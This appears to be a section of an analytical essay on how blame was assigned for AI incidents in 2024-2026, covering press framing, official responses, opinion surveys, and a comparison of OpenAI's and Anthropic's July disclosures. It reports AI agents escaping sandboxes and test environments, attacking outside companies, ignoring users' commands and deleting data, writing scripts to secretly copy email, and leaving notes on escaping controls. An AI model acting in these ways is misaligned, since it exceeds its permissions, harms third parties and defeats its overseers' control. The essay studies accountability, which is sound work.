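Proposals in September went beyond test security. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Hindustan Times reports that the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway announced a declaration calling for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Such a ban would apply to a model regardless of who had caused the last incident.

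The same article describes draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India that calls for a way to switch off the models banks use. The Reserve Bank published it on 24 June, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the attack.

The first prediction holds for GTG-1002, for the agent errors and for Anthropic's measures in July, but the Hugging Face case weakens it as evidence. OpenAI had said publicly that its models broke out, yet the first official demands still concerned test environments, records and staff. If officials respond this way even when a developer attributes an incident to its models, similar remedies elsewhere are weak evidence that blaming people caused them, because settings are what companies and officials can change first.

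### Who talked about the models

The second prediction is false if taken literally. Yudkowsky, Soares and Shambaugh all described incidents as misalignment without waiting for a developer to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares used the word for the chatbot cases while OpenAI was treating them as a matter of safeguards, and Shambaugh used it for the agent that attacked him.

Journalists sometimes contradicted companies' explanations and blamed the AI. Amazon denied that AI had caused the Cost Explorer outage, but Tom's Hardware's headline attributed it to an "AI coding bot blunder". Axios blamed "misbehaving AI agents" and listed the outage alongside wrongful-death suits and Anthropic's finding that a Claude model could attempt blackmail in tests. The list also included an agent that deleted the email of Summer Yue, a security researcher at Meta, while ignoring her commands. Yue said she had become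 overconfident after weeks of using the agent on a test inbox, but Axios presented the case as one of an AI ignoring orders.

Amazon's explanation did not keep the agent out of the news. But calling it "misbehaving" did not explain why Kiro made the choice it did, or tell readers whether it would do so again. Answering that would have required an investigation by someone with access to the logs, and Amazon has not published one.

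GTG-1002 fits the prediction better. The first politicians to respond discussed regulation or China, and none of them asked why the model had done work it was trained to refuse.

After OpenAI's admission of 21 July, much of the press described the models as making the decisions. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, wrote that they had "autonomously decided to hack another company". Some researchers objected. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that this language deflected some criticism from OpenAI, when people had decided to switch off the safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes him as saying that the AI had "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, paraphrased OpenAI's position in Straight Arrow's *Publicity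 stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame".

Cools was right about the safeguards, but the investigators' later account weakens his point about the prompt. They reported that OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified weakness, and that some agents abandoned their own task to help the group. Cools wanted to stop a company from shifting blame onto its model, and this led him to overlook evidence about how the model behaved.

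The neuroscientist Anil Seth, discussing Anthropic's incidents on BBC radio, warned against human-sounding language and said that the company's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed (2026) quotes this with approval in *‘Going rogue’*. Seth's description fits Anthropic's July account fairly well, but not the experiments published in September, in which Mythos 5 often continued after acknowledging that its target might be real. His remark is one of the clearer signs that an informed outsider accepted an explanation that made the model's behaviour seem unremarkable.

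In late August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly told businesses that the issue in several of the summer's cases was an unintended opening, such as a configuration error, rather than a malicious objective. That is true, but a model can be misaligned without malice, and Anthropic later found recklessness.

Officials more readily blamed both the company and the AI system. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, led the coalition of 15 states. In her office's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, she said OpenAI had badly managed a security test, then added that "The AI weaponized itself". The states did not ask how OpenAI had trained the model. But the records they told OpenAI to keep included notes an agent had left on how to escape its controls, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over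 the Hugging Face hack*, and alignment researchers would want those notes as much as prosecutors would.

The term "loss of control" spread faster than any discussion of alignment. In September a United Nations scientific panel described it as a practical threshold rather than science fiction. Hindustan Times reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and gave OpenAI as his example. He explained that the agents broke in because OpenAI had given them the goal of doing well in an exam. People can evidently recognise a loss of control and still attribute it to a human decision.

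Developers also became more willing to discuss training. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nobody was harmed. OpenAI said it was uncertain but suggested that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Anthropic had offered no comparable explanation of Claude's behaviour in its report on GTG-1002 a year earlier.

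### What surveys can show

No content analysis appears to have measured whom the press blamed for the incidents of 2024 to 2026. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes the nearest study, which examined general coverage of AI in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023, before the first of these incidents. Any statement about whom the press blamed therefore rests on examples, including the ones above, which are not a random sample.

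There are several surveys of public opinion, though most asked who should answer for an incident rather than what had caused it.

| Survey | Situation | Whom people held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, British public | AI systems break into other organisations during tests | The company that built and deployed the AI, 56%; individual researchers or engineers, 14%; government, 8%; the company broken into, 7% |
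| Eskenzi PR, British public | A personal AI agent breaks the law | The company that built it, 40%; the service it was using, 25%; its user, 18% |
| Wharton School, over 1,000 business leaders | An AI system makes a serious mistake at work | The employee, the employee's manager and the risk team, about a quarter each; the AI vendor, about 10% |

YouGov ran its survey after the test break-ins became public. The second set of figures comes from TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*, and the third from Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*. The developer's share of the blame falls as the setting moves from a laboratory to an office. That could be because there are more people to blame in a workplace, but the surveys also differed in their questions and respondents, and Eskenzi is a public relations agency.

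None of the three results includes the AI itself as an answer. They show that people blamed companies, but a person who chose "the company" may have been thinking of a badly secured test, a badly trained model, or both.

Mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues could assign some fault to the AI. They did so in 37 to 40 per cent of responses to the two cases in which the company that deployed it had contributed to the harm, and in 10 to 16 per cent of responses to the two cases in which the company had not. If blaming the company drew blame away from the AI, one would expect the opposite. The four stories differed in other ways, though, so the company's role may not be the reason. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the careless developer did little to change how people rated the AI.

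Polls from September suggest that the public was still worried about the models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share feared that people would use them to harm others. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow down AI development and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Both polls came after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their findings of misalignment, so they cannot show what people believed while companies were still blaming users and settings.

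A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* rewrote articles about AI to present the system either as acting on its own or as a tool that people used. Researchers could do the same with incident reports and ask readers both who was at fault and whether the model needed further study.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart

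Two disclosures in July 2026, OpenAI's on the 21st and Anthropic's on the 30th, are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Both companies were testing their models' hacking ability, and in both cases the models attacked outsiders nobody had meant them to attack. But OpenAI named its models as the cause, while Anthropic named a misconfigured test.

The first attribution does not seem to have decided whether anyone examined the model. If it had, OpenAI should have reached a finding of misalignment quickly, and Anthropic late or never. OpenAI published its finding after 36 days and Anthropic after 41. Anthropic also published more detailed experiments on its models' behaviour, although it had begun by playing down the role of alignment.

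The official reactions differed much more. Congress and the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, while Anthropic faced nothing on the same scale. But the incidents differed in many ways besides the cause each company named.

| Difference | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | They exploited an unknown flaw | They used a connection left open by mistake |
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked one company | Six runs, each by a single copy of Claude |
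| Coordination | More than 70,000 messages and files | None |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced the breach before anyone knew its source | Anthropic, which searched its own records |
| Order | First to disclose | Second, after OpenAI's case had prompted the search |

The attack's scale and coordination cannot explain the early reaction, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about them at the time. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) points out that until the reports of 26 August, people thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The House subcommittee and the 15 states had written more than three weeks before those reports.

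How the models got out and which company disclosed first are better explanations. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that officials may have singled out OpenAI partly because its model had found a new flaw, which takes more serious hacking ability than using an open connection. OpenAI also had the disadvantage of disclosing first. By 30 July, it was no longer unprecedented for a company to report that its models had broken into someone else's systems.

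The two attributions were also less opposed than they seem, because OpenAI barely mentioned alignment in July and Anthropic published some of the evidence against its own conclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not investigate independently of each other. Less than a week after Anthropic's report, AISI described much worse behaviour by Mythos 5 in tests where nobody had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI then admitted misalignment. Without that pressure, Anthropic might have taken longer to revise its account, or never revised it.

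The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much a label matters, but they do show that an inquiry can continue after an incident is first attributed to settings. The comparison is also weak evidence about companies under less scrutiny. Anthropic had the transcripts, employed people who study alignment and was willing to publish results that embarrassed it. Amazon's customers could not have rerun Kiro on the systems it deleted, and outsiders still cannot repeat the GTG-1002 attack with the information Claude had at the time.

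### Other explanations for the missing attention

People may have ignored the models in the agent errors because those incidents did little damage. Cost Explorer was down for only 13 hours, and several users recovered their data. But the amount of damage doesn't explain the response to other incidents. The chatbot cases involved deaths, but officials mostly responded with protections for children. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, yet it drew more official questions about AI than any other incident.

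The Mexican breach is even harder to explain this way. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that the intruder stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, and took administrative control of Jalisco state's computer systems. The breach still got little attention outside specialist circles.

It also contained a sign of undirected behaviour. The essay cites an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security firm, into a related break-in at a Mexican water utility. The attackers had not previously aimed to reach the equipment that runs the physical plant. Dragos found that Claude identified those systems on its own, judged them a "crown jewel asset" and worked out a possible way in.

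This case may be the best example of an attribution hiding an alignment failure or loss of control. An investigator who classifies it as misuse has little reason to ask why Claude extended the attack. But Claude's behaviour is ambiguous, because an intruder who asks for help with a utility's network probably wants to know which systems are valuable, and Claude may have inferred that. Hardly anyone had heard of the case, which explains the lack of attention to Claude's behaviour at least as well as the misuse label does.

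The human explanation is often correct. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer where an employee automated customer emails. A mistake in the instructions caused the system to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a faulty prompt put an expensive device on sale at an 85 per cent discount. As described, both systems followed their instructions, and a study of their dispositions would probably have found nothing. If most agent failures are like these, it is sensible for a manager to suspect the instructions first. This becomes a problem when the instructions were clear, like the order Replit's agent ignored, and the manager still investigates nothing else.

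Before the middle of 2026, people assigning blame also had less evidence of alignment failure or loss of control. Reports of agent errors usually included a few screenshots and the agent's own apology. Nobody had published reruns of a real incident with edited evidence, as Anthropic did in September 2026. But laboratories had already reported worrying behaviour. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an Alibaba agent, reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections without authorisation. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model had escaped a sandbox.

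Mythos's escape fits the thesis poorly. Anthropic named the model, described what it had done and blamed no user, yet officials took little notice. Attributing an incident to the model is evidently not enough to make people pay attention. Attribution may not even be the main factor, if *What Makes a Warning Shot?* is right that presentation matters so much.

Commercial interests can explain why companies choose particular attributions. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming user error suits it better than blaming a faulty agent. OpenAI's interests were mixed. Its talk of rogue models may have been meant as advertising, and TechRadar joked that the only consequence for big companies is an apology that doubles as a demonstration of what their models can do. But by 7 August, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) was reporting that the incident was costing OpenAI millions.

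These motives are largely compatible with the thesis, because a company can use an attribution to turn attention away from its model. Political and legal interests offer a more direct alternative explanation. Attorneys general enforce consumer-protection and data-privacy laws against companies. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office called the incident a massive data breach, a category its staff already knew how to investigate. An office like this would probably have asked about OpenAI's conduct whatever cause OpenAI had named, so blame framing isn't needed to explain the lack of questions about training.

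### Whether blaming companies achieved more

Some critics would reject the complaint behind the thesis because they think the real danger is that people blame the model, which cannot pay damages, lose a licence or testify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their agents. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* similarly criticises headlines that turn products into "fall guys". Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, describes "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business customer and user each blame someone else.

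The record supports much of this. Nearly all the pressure that forced information out of OpenAI came from people who held the company responsible: the families' lawsuits, the states' letter, Alabama's subpoena and other executives' demands for disclosure. A campaign against "rogue AI" would have had no defendant to sue. Some of the evidence obtained or preserved this way concerns the models. The Raines' complaint revealed test scores and moderation records, and the states' demand to preserve documents protects logs that OpenAI might otherwise have deleted.

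Some evidence also suggests that blaming the AI disadvantages victims, since some of the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues moved the AI's share of fault to the victim. However, participants who attributed more planning ability or feeling to everyday AI systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI. The correlations were only about 0.1, and the data were compatible with no relationship. The effect may therefore depend less on human-sounding language than the critics suppose.

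Blaming a company does not guarantee that it will respond adequately. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged as official responses and found that 97 per cent did not meet the database's definition of one. When companies commented only because a journalist or regulator had asked, they often blamed a customer or supplier. After hospitals found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers had been able to tailor it. The few responses that met the definition promised improvement but did not say what the company had learned.

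What a company takes the blame for also matters. In July Anthropic accepted responsibility for a misconfigured test, and in November Irregular's chief executive did the same. Both held a company responsible, but neither explained why Mythos 5 had kept going. A lawsuit over a design defect, by contrast, holds the company responsible for how it trained the model. The objection therefore defends the families' approach well but defends "user error" poorly, because "user error" holds neither the developer nor the model responsible. In the Wharton survey, about three quarters of managers chose someone inside their own organisation.

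Courts can already recognise an employee's wrongdoing and still make the employer pay. When an employee harms someone while working, courts generally add the employee's share of fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court combined the shares into 64 per cent, which passed the state's 60 per cent threshold for making the employer liable for the entire award. If courts treated AI agents similarly, a jury could find that an agent had ignored its instructions without reducing what the victim received. The victim's lawyers would then have a reason to prove exactly what the agent did.
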